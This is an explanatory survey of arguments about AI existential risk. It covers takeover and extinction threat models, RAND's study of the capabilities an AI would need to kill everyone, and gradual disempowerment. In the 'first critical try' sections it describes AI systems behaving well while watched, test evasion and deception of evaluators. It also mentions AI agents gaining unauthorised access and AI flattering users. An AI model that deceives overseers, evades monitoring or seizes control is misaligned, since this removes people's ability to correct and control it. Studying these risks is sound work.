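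Life recovered from every past mass extinction, but only after the worst conditions had eased. The dust from an asteroid strike settles, whereas an AI would still be there and could keep taking the land, light and raw materials that life would need to recover.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy. If an AI kept doubling that use with nuclear fusion, which would add heat to the planet instead of redirecting sunlight, its waste heat would equal the heat from the Sun after between twelve and thirteen doublings. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to give off. Ignoring changes in clouds and water vapour, the average surface temperature would therefore rise from about 15°C to roughly 70°C, which is too hot for almost all animals and plants.

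Some microbes grow at over 100°C and others live kilometres underground, so killing all life would take far more than making the surface unbearable for animals. It would also take an industry thousands of times larger than today's, using a power source that nobody has yet made practical. The argument includes no reason to think the work would be finished in months.

A persistent cause doesn't always prevent recovery either. Cyanobacteria never stopped producing oxygen, and life adapted to it, though it had millions of years to do so. An AI capable of such projects might also prefer to work elsewhere, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. It would lose very little by leaving the planet alone, so even a slight preference for a living Earth might be enough for it to do so. An AI without that preference could leave the Earth in darkness by collecting the sunlight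 before it arrived. The claim about other life has much less support than the claim about human control, because it depends on every earlier step and on an enormous building programme.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first attempt to align an AI that could take over. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that people will use clumsy methods on this attempt, because simple and reliable ones usually come later. For example, neural networks used a complicated mathematical function for decades, even though it passed training signals badly from layer to layer, until researchers found that a much simpler one worked better. A future textbook might contain equally simple ways to align a superintelligence, but the people who build the first superintelligence will not have it.

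Practising on weaker systems might not help enough. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AI too weak to take over has a good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, but one that is strong enough may not. Developers would then first see the difference too late to use what they learned.

Tests can fail even without deliberate deception. Carlsmith retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms had no understanding of what he was doing, but they evolved to recognise the test and stop multiplying while it lasted. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to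 do the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time, so some still passed. Ofria noticed these failures and could change his program. According to the argument, people could not learn in this way from a failure on the first critical try.

Christiano says that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. He accepts the first, that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can't learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build and study small models of deception, and measure how well they understand a network's inner workings. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so their methods would not have to keep working across one huge jump in capability. Training tends to reward impressive work, which makes it hard for a system to hide its abilities for years. He thinks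 that by the time an AI could easily overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, less capable systems would already have killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research.

He sees a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He mainly fears that companies will be able to sell useful products without solving alignment, and so won't be forced to solve it in time. Carlsmith has a similar worry about early accidents. Penalising a system for lying, for instance, may train it only to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so visible accidents could become rarer while the underlying problem remained.

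The risk of a takeover therefore depends heavily on how long people have to work with systems that are nearly capable of one. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Problem* estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. The number is a guess, but it shows why the speed of progress matters even to people who accept MIRI's general concern.

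In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. He traces both to a chain of claims, begun by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, that an intelligence explosion will produce a superintelligence and misalignment will make it lethal. He reads them as saying that this will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. That reading fits *AI 2027* better than the book, whose main claim is about what would happen if superintelligence were built. That claim could still be true if superintelligence took fifty years to arrive. Evidence that AI abilities rise slowly near the dangerous level would weaken the book's case more than a late arrival would, because people would then have time to find and correct failures.

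Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a single decisive test. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes what a system can do from how much power people give it. They expect that companies will normally want an AI to prove reliable in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so most failures should appear while the damage is still small. Developers can also restrict each system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They want many institutions to share this work, because one tightly guarded barrier against dangerous AI would be a single point of failure.

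Resilience is a good defence against any failure that leaves institutions working, and it would help even if forecasts about superintelligence are wrong. It would do much less after a successful takeover, since nobody would be able to recover. A record of reliability would mislead people if a system behaved well to get more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and reduce, whereas MIRI expects detection to fail against a mind much more capable than its examiners. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence against relying on permissions, because the agents involved gained access that nobody had given them.

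### One system or fifty

Bostrom's scenario ends with one AI in charge, but Carlsmith says the danger does not depend on this. Chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them, even though no single person or government rules the world. Humans could likewise lose all influence while many AI systems competed with one another. People might also hand over control gradually, without any attack.

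Having more systems creates more opportunities for a fatal failure. Suppose that developers release 50 systems, and each has a 1% chance of attempting a takeover that would succeed if nothing stopped it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 are safe is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one such attempt.

The other systems might stop it, however. They could watch for suspicious behaviour, repair weaknesses in computer networks or refuse to cooperate, and some might do so simply to protect their own position. The total changes greatly with the assumptions:

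| Assumption | Chance of at least one takeover |
|---|---|
| 50 independent systems, and nothing stops a failure | 39% |
| 50 independent systems, and the others stop nine failures in ten | 5% |
| 50 systems that all share the same flaw or all lack it | 1%, but all 50 would fail together |

The last row describes a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once from a shared cause. It has the lowest chance of disaster, but the defence in the row above would not work because no sound system would be left to help. Real systems probably lie in between. Companies compete, but they use similar training methods and much of the same data.

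Rivalry between AI systems would not necessarily protect people. MIRI points out that humans could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, so the first would have a motive to act before they did. Carlsmith adds that systems with different goals might cooperate against humans. Rivalry would keep people in control only if at least some of the powerful systems sided with people or benefited from keeping them in charge.

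### The academic evidence

Much of this debate has taken place in books, reports and online forums, so Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked how well the peer-reviewed literature supports its arguments. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 188 publications. After checking abstracts and full texts, they kept 81 that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

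Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious, without saying how. Others gave precise probabilities for events that have never happened. One proposed a 5% limit on the cumulative risk from creating powerful AI, and another suggested that a particular kind of AI agent could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look objective. They also found that almost none of the papers considered the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI depends on. Thorstad was an exception, having argued in earlier work that physical limits and declining research productivity would probably slow any intelligence explosion.

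The search excluded books and blogs, which leaves out *Superintelligence* and most of Yudkowsky's writing, and it was done before the 2025 book came out. The complaint about consciousness also barely weakens the main argument. MIRI says a system can pursue goals without human-like desires or emotions, and gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that relentlessly plays to win. The sceptics' literature has a similar gap. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that their objections get plenty of media coverage but little scholarly examination.

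The complaint about material conditions is harder to answer. Carlsmith at least lists the obstacles an AI would face, and MIRI admits that experiments take time, but neither explains how a rogue system would keep enough chips and electricity while people tried to cut off its supply.

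## RAND's study of whether AI could kill every human

Even an AI that had overcome all opposition would face a physical problem if it set out to kill everyone, because some eight billion people live in almost every climate on Earth. In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, published a study of this problem called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. RAND is an American research institute best known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, gives his own account of the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

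### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widespread for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but confirming it is much harder, because finding a few scenarios unconvincing doesn't rule out the others.

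Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers, so they examined how an AI would have to go about killing everyone. They considered three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

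The RAND study also used a much stricter standard than the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe, counting only the death of every human. An AI that killed 99% of people would not meet that standard, so a finding that a technology could not cause extinction does not rule out billions of deaths.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate warming

The team reached a different verdict on each technology:

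| Technology | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too scattered |
| Pathogens | Possibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate warming of the planet | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

The RAND researchers imagined an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

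The team considered a pandemic a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing 800,000 survivors to 4,000 would mean killing 99.5% of them, and they would be the hardest people to reach. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. An AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not show that humanity was likely to end this way, but they could not rule it out.

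The RAND researchers think ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that AI's contribution is unclear. People could in principle release these gases without AI, so the scenario shows that extinction is physically possible but is weaker evidence of a danger specific to AI.

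An attacker could also combine methods, so that one killed the survivors of another. According to the report, a much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and might die out later even if it was large enough to recover. Judging each technology separately therefore understates the danger by an unknown amount.

### Why the team rules out an accident

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

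- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan in time
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last of these matters because AI still depends on people for electricity and repairs. According to the report, if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would stop working before it could reach the survivors. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to wait until machines could supply its electricity and repairs.

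These requirements explain why the team thinks extinction could not happen by accident. A malfunction might start a war or release a disease, but it would not then search for isolated survivors or hide a large chemical industry from inspectors. People would resist, adapt and flee, and something would have to keep defeating those efforts until nobody was left.

But the intent could come from a person, so RAND's argument applies to misuse as well as to misaligned AI. An AI could also adopt extinction as a step towards some other goal, like the mathematical machine in Bostrom's example, which kills people while turning the solar system into a computer. The team's conclusion is therefore consistent with the view that a dangerous AI need not be malicious.

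It also covers only the technologies the team examined, so it does not address MIRI's scenario of an AI whose industry overheats the Earth as a by-product.

Some scenarios may not need all four capabilities. The Sociable's account of deliberate warming lists only three, leaving out the ability to operate without people. An AI that did not need to survive its own plan might manage without that ability, because gases that last for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working.

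Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have observed systems that can scheme and deceive. He describes the extinction scenarios as immensely difficult to carry out but does not dismiss them as absurd.

### The reply that control matters more than killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar technologies. It mainly argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone.

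The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about 0.01%. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate people's beliefs or hire people with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any method and over any length of time.

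One commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could kill everyone. The objection is fair, since evidence that an AI could take control with few deaths does not make extinction more likely unless the AI also aims to kill everyone. The Observatory itself includes this condition when it says that extinction could follow "if desired".

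Control would nonetheless remove some of the obstacles RAND identified. A ruler with power over the whole world could find communities that tried to isolate themselves from a pandemic, restrict their movements and order some people to attack others. It would also have less need to hide its plans. The Observatory is right that a slow extinction after a takeover could be easier than the rapid one RAND studied.

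Rotterdam is a poor model for a permanent takeover, though. The bombing came after several days of fighting a German invasion, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, so the 1,150 deaths were not the only reason the Dutch surrendered. They also expected most of their people to live if they stopped fighting. People who expected a conqueror to exterminate them would have much less reason to surrender, although an AI could lie about its plans.

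The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside power to end it, which makes permanence more plausible but does not prove it. In the discussion below its reply, the Observatory says that humans would probably never regain control once they lost it, giving an AI "billions of years" to carry out its plans. This assumes that the AI would have something like a permanent decisive strategic advantage.

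Later work at RAND gives the Observatory's view some support. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency responses to a dangerous AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area; a worldwide internet shutdown; and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three was reliable, and all risked catastrophic side effects. These findings are a reason to doubt that people could quickly recover control, but they provide little evidence about whether people could do so over decades.

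### Evidence for every step

RAND and the Observatory each focus on part of the path to a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki, in an October 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, require separate evidence for every step, from the first failure to the failure of recovery.

RAND's evidence mainly concerns how far the harm could spread and whether anyone would survive. The team began by assuming that an AI wanted everyone dead. They found that the AI would need to deceive people, but we can't infer from this how often deception would succeed against people trying to stop it. The Observatory assumes that an AI would seek control and offers a historical example of how it might get it. The Observatory has the least evidence for the final step, that people would never regain control. Neither RAND nor the Observatory has shown a complete path from today's AI systems to extinction.

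Sienicki and Sienicki use a formula that helps to separate the two positions:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three permanent losses: extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three losses once C has happened. The last term is the chance of a permanent loss without C.

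They give no values for these terms, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and humanity would have a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards. The catastrophe then contributes 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, to the total. If there is also a 2% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total is 2.5%, most of it from the last term.

RAND's findings bear only partly on Q, because Q also requires survivors to be able to rebuild and govern themselves. A takeover that killed very few people might not count as a catastrophe of this size, in which case it would belong in the last term. RAND could therefore be right that killing everyone is extremely hard, and the Observatory could still be right that the total risk is high.

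The preprint reports no experiments and estimates no probabilities, so it cannot settle how large the risk is. It does suggest narrower quantities that researchers could measure, including how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it, and whether essential services recover after a disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that results from local incidents may not carry over to a worldwide disaster.

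### What dispersal protects against

Whether a scattered population would last depends on what happens to the survivors. Luisa Rodriguez considered this in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where she estimated whether various disasters would lead to extinction within about a generation:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
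| 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Above 50% |

These are her best guesses. The 90% and 99.99% cases also assume damaged infrastructure and a temporary change in the climate, while the last two rows leave out such hardships.

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people. This is lower than Vermeer's few thousand, but both figures are less than a millionth of humanity. A population below the minimum would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez notes that the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a group of about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. That group had neighbours and a working economy, so the example is better evidence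 about genetics than about surviving a collapse.

Survivors would also need practical skills. The more than 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to hunt and live. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for themselves. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people evenly across the population, 100,000 to 200,000 of the survivors would be subsistence farmers.

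Her calculation of the benefits of dispersal starts with eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same eight million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same odds for each group, the chance of extinction rises to 45%.

Having many separate groups of people makes extinction less likely only to the extent that the groups would die out for different reasons. If there is a 20% chance that a single cause will kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 20%, however many groups there are. A drought or a failed harvest usually affects only one region. Deliberate warming on the scale RAND considered would eventually affect every group, and so would an AI that kept looking for survivors.

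Dispersal protects people well against a disaster that strikes once and then fades, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that isolated communities escape, but much less against an opponent that can follow them anywhere. Mammoths lived on three continents and still died out, most probably because of human hunters.

Humanity's dispersal also does not prevent permanent disempowerment. A remote farming community might escape an AI's attention for centuries and still have no influence over what happens elsewhere.

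Some precautions would improve people's chances of surviving a disaster whether or not AI caused it. Vermeer, who opposes shutting down AI development, recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for new diseases. These measures would make it harder to kill everyone, but they would do little to help people regain control once they had lost it.

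## Permanent loss of human influence without a single takeover

RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory both considered an AI that sets out to kill people or to rule them. Some researchers think people could lose control of their future without any such AI, through many smaller changes that each seem reasonable at the time.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by one superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many less severe disruptions, which weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission makes almost no difference by itself.

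Her main example is set in 2035. Several problems build up separately before anything collapses. Fake videos become so convincing that people can't tell what really happened. Criminals use AI to break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power and communications systems. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Automated trading makes markets more volatile.

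Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and riots follow. Disinformation that spread before the blackout makes it harder to restore order, and errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but the world economy was growing again the following year, so it gives little reason to expect permanent damage. Her scenario makes a global breakdown easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain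 what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. She recommends testing her hypothesis with computer simulations.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence without a sudden shock, in a process that might even look like prosperity. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting or boycotting a company, but more because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI removed that need, the systems could drift away from what people want, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

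People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply would shrink that share, and with it people's influence as customers. Companies that insisted on having humans make decisions would lose business to companies that let AI make them. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would make automation still more attractive.

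Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities, which could lead to extinction.

States need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which has given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and grant them rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do the policing, so governments would have less to fear from ignoring their citizens. Rentier states, which are funded largely by income from oil or other resources, are the nearest existing example.

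*Position* (2026) uses the same example to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. It says most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are closer to relative disempowerment because their governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so resource wealth does not always undo established institutions, although Norway also still needs its citizens to work.

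Culture has also depended on people. Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from cultural material could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early and fairly harmless example, "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of instructions can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

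### How one loss leads to another

Companies that profit from replacing workers could use those profits to sway politicians and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. That could make it harder for people to use one of these systems to correct another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies.

A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can afford things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. If it restricts AI-made propaganda to protect voters, it gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more power would help only if AI-made culture had not already changed what they wanted.

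In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for describing only the feedback that makes things worse. People usually fight back when a technology threatens their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

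Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but expect AI surveillance and policing to make it much harder. Jedlička himself accepts that crushing a revolt might fix a society's path for decades or even permanently. He is right that people would probably contest the decline, but the machine-breakers failed to stop mechanization. British workers won the vote and strong unions later, when factories and armies needed them in huge numbers.

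### What could make the loss permanent

An AI dictator could keep people from recovering power. Without one, something else would have to make the loss of human influence permanent. The causes usually proposed are lost skills, dependence on AI, competition between states or companies, and lost bargaining power.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skills with an equation:

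growth of H = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people hand over to AI. The first term of the equation represents learning through practice, at a rate set by α, and the second represents forgetting, at a rate set by β. The forgetting rates are based on studies such as one of experienced doctors, whose detection of precancerous growths fell by 21% when they lost AI assistance after twelve weeks.

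Skill collapses suddenly in their simulations. It stays above 0.8 while AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts, then drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 85% and 0.16 at 90%. They add that recovery from near zero would be extremely slow even without AI, taking about 100/α.

Their equation gives a much faster recovery. If people stop delegating, so that D is zero, skill climbs from nothing to one half in a time of about 4.6/α, because each gain speeds up the next. That is only about twice as long as people would need if they had kept a tenth of their skill. In this model, the main obstacle to recovery is that people keep delegating to a more capable AI.

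History also suggests that people can regain lost skills. The Greeks lost the use of writing after about 1200 BC and regained it some four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. They had literate neighbours to learn from. After a worldwide loss there would be no such neighbours, though people might learn from books and AI tutors instead. Preventing the loss looks easier than reversing it. In one experiment that Park and colleagues cite, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did 17% worse in exams taken without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no decline.

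Reversing dependence on a technology is hard but rarely impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI could become like the power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous disruption. Jedlička gives the example of railway track width, which is hard to change once a country has built its network. Yet the United States replaced more than twenty incompatible widths with one standard. A society could plausibly rebuild its institutions around human decisions too, if it could keep essential services running during the change.

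Competition could prevent anyone from restoring human control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as a slow and costly step and remove it, until nobody can challenge their decisions. A government or company that put people back in charge on its own might fall behind its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to change together. International agreements can solve this kind of problem, as the one on ozone-destroying chemicals did, but cooperation is harder when security is at stake. The major powers have kept their nuclear weapons, although the world's arsenals have shrunk by about four-fifths since the 1980s.

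Lost bargaining power looks the hardest to restore. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and politically dominant, lost ground to entrepreneurs and never regained its old position. Groups that gained power against the wishes of their rulers usually had labour, taxes or military service to withhold. People whom no institution needed would have none of these. No whole society has been in that position, so history can't show that the loss would be permanent, but people would lack the usual means of reversing it.

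### Ownership, votes and honest advice

The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could keep their economic power without earning wages. They would still own companies and land, AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. Because ownership is so unequal, the essay predicts that a small group of humans will end up with most of the power.

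In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit's team pointed out that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say over them. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power through slow, unnoticed drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which seems more like a takeover. The landed aristocracy is a better precedent, since many families kept their estates but lost influence as new industries grew.

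Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of the paper, asks whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad, since few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But former aristocrats still live under governments that need people and answer to them as voters, and a humanity with no influence would have no such guarantee.

People might also keep the right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expects humans to retain the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections could continue, but fear that voting would decide less and less as politicians came to rely on AI to write laws and even to tell them what the law was. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions even today serve people well enough to correct themselves.

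*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more serious objection to the argument. It argues that a fairly small number of people run the leading states and AI companies, and that if their AI systems told them the truth, they would see the danger coming and could agree to avoid it. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to a wiser, well-aligned AI might be good for people.

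Kulveit's team replies that a government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they control them. Another reply, from the essay itself, is that customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies may stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. These replies are plausible, but they weaken the claim that disempowerment can happen without misalignment, because an AI that hides a coming disaster from its user, or puts an institution ahead of the people the institution exists for, is misaligned in an important sense.

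Advice from an AI could also cause people to lose power without noticing. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines the loss as the gap between what a person could originally have achieved and what they achieve after the AI influences them. This definition would cover advice that makes no difference today but closes off choices later.

Even if the essay is right that a few humans would keep control, most of humanity could permanently lose its influence. That outcome would resemble the lasting worldwide dictatorship that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

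### The missing threshold

The essay also suggests that people can wait to deal with gradual disempowerment, because a slow problem leaves time to respond. Waiting works only if people notice the problem while they still have the power to act. Even if a measurement showed that people have little influence today, it would not establish that the loss was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanence as a separate question.

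Researchers have begun to propose ways of measuring people's current influence. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) suggests also measuring how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. People may override an AI less often simply because it has improved, so a drop in overrides does not necessarily show a loss of influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly notes that programmers may let AI write all their code and feel more capable as a result.

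*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for warning signs in real chatbot use. By November 2025, about 5% of the interactions it examined had a mild potential to distort the user's view of reality. The potential to distort people's values and actions was also rising, with the sharpest increases after May 2025. The figures come from interactions that users had rated, which may not be typical, and they measure potential harm, not actual harm.

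Park and colleagues propose a threshold at 85% of expert ability, but it is not much use as a warning, because crossing it evidently doesn't show how much time is left. By their own scoring, GPT-4 passed it in March 2023. The lack of a sudden collapse in human skill since then doesn't refute their model, which predicts where skill will eventually settle.

Moon and Boudreaux make a more practical suggestion, which is to check whether an organisation could return its decisions to people. A hospital might run for a week without its AI systems, for example, to find out which tasks the staff could no longer do. This would test the staff's skills and their dependence on AI, but it would not show whether the hospital could give up AI and still compete with hospitals that kept it.

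The argument that people could permanently lose influence worldwide doesn't have to rely on one dominant AI. Many governments and companies could adopt different systems for the same competitive reasons, and people might lack the leverage to change course. Showing that no single AI could defeat humanity would not answer this argument. Supporting it takes more than tests of what an AI model can do. It also takes evidence about institutions, such as whether organisations ever take decisions back from AI, what happens to those that do, and whether governments still listen to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need.

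## Two failures that spread widely and were contained

Ordinary software occasionally breaks in many countries at once, which provides some evidence about whether organisations can recover from a failing system. The largest recent case involved no AI decision-making, and people reversed almost all of it within ten days. Two years later, AI agents broke into another company's computers, and people stopped them, but with more difficulty.

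### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update. Its program Falcon runs inside the core of the Windows operating system to watch for attacks, so an error in Falcon can crash the whole computer. The update was a small file of rules for recognising suspicious activity. One rule required Falcon to check a twenty-first piece of data, but the program supplied only twenty. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. Earlier files of the same kind had accepted anything in the twenty-first place, so nobody had noticed the mismatch.

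CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to large organisations that other people relied on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, banks and broadcasters lost their systems, and some American emergency call centres stopped working normally. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

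The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Delta Air Lines alone, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, claimed to have lost $500 million. The Parametrix figure is roughly one two-thousandth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic used as a threshold for a global catastrophe.

Withdrawing the file did not help machines that had already crashed, because they could not stay on long enough to receive the fix. Technicians often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. The repair depended on people having working phones, unaffected computers and knowledge of what had gone wrong.

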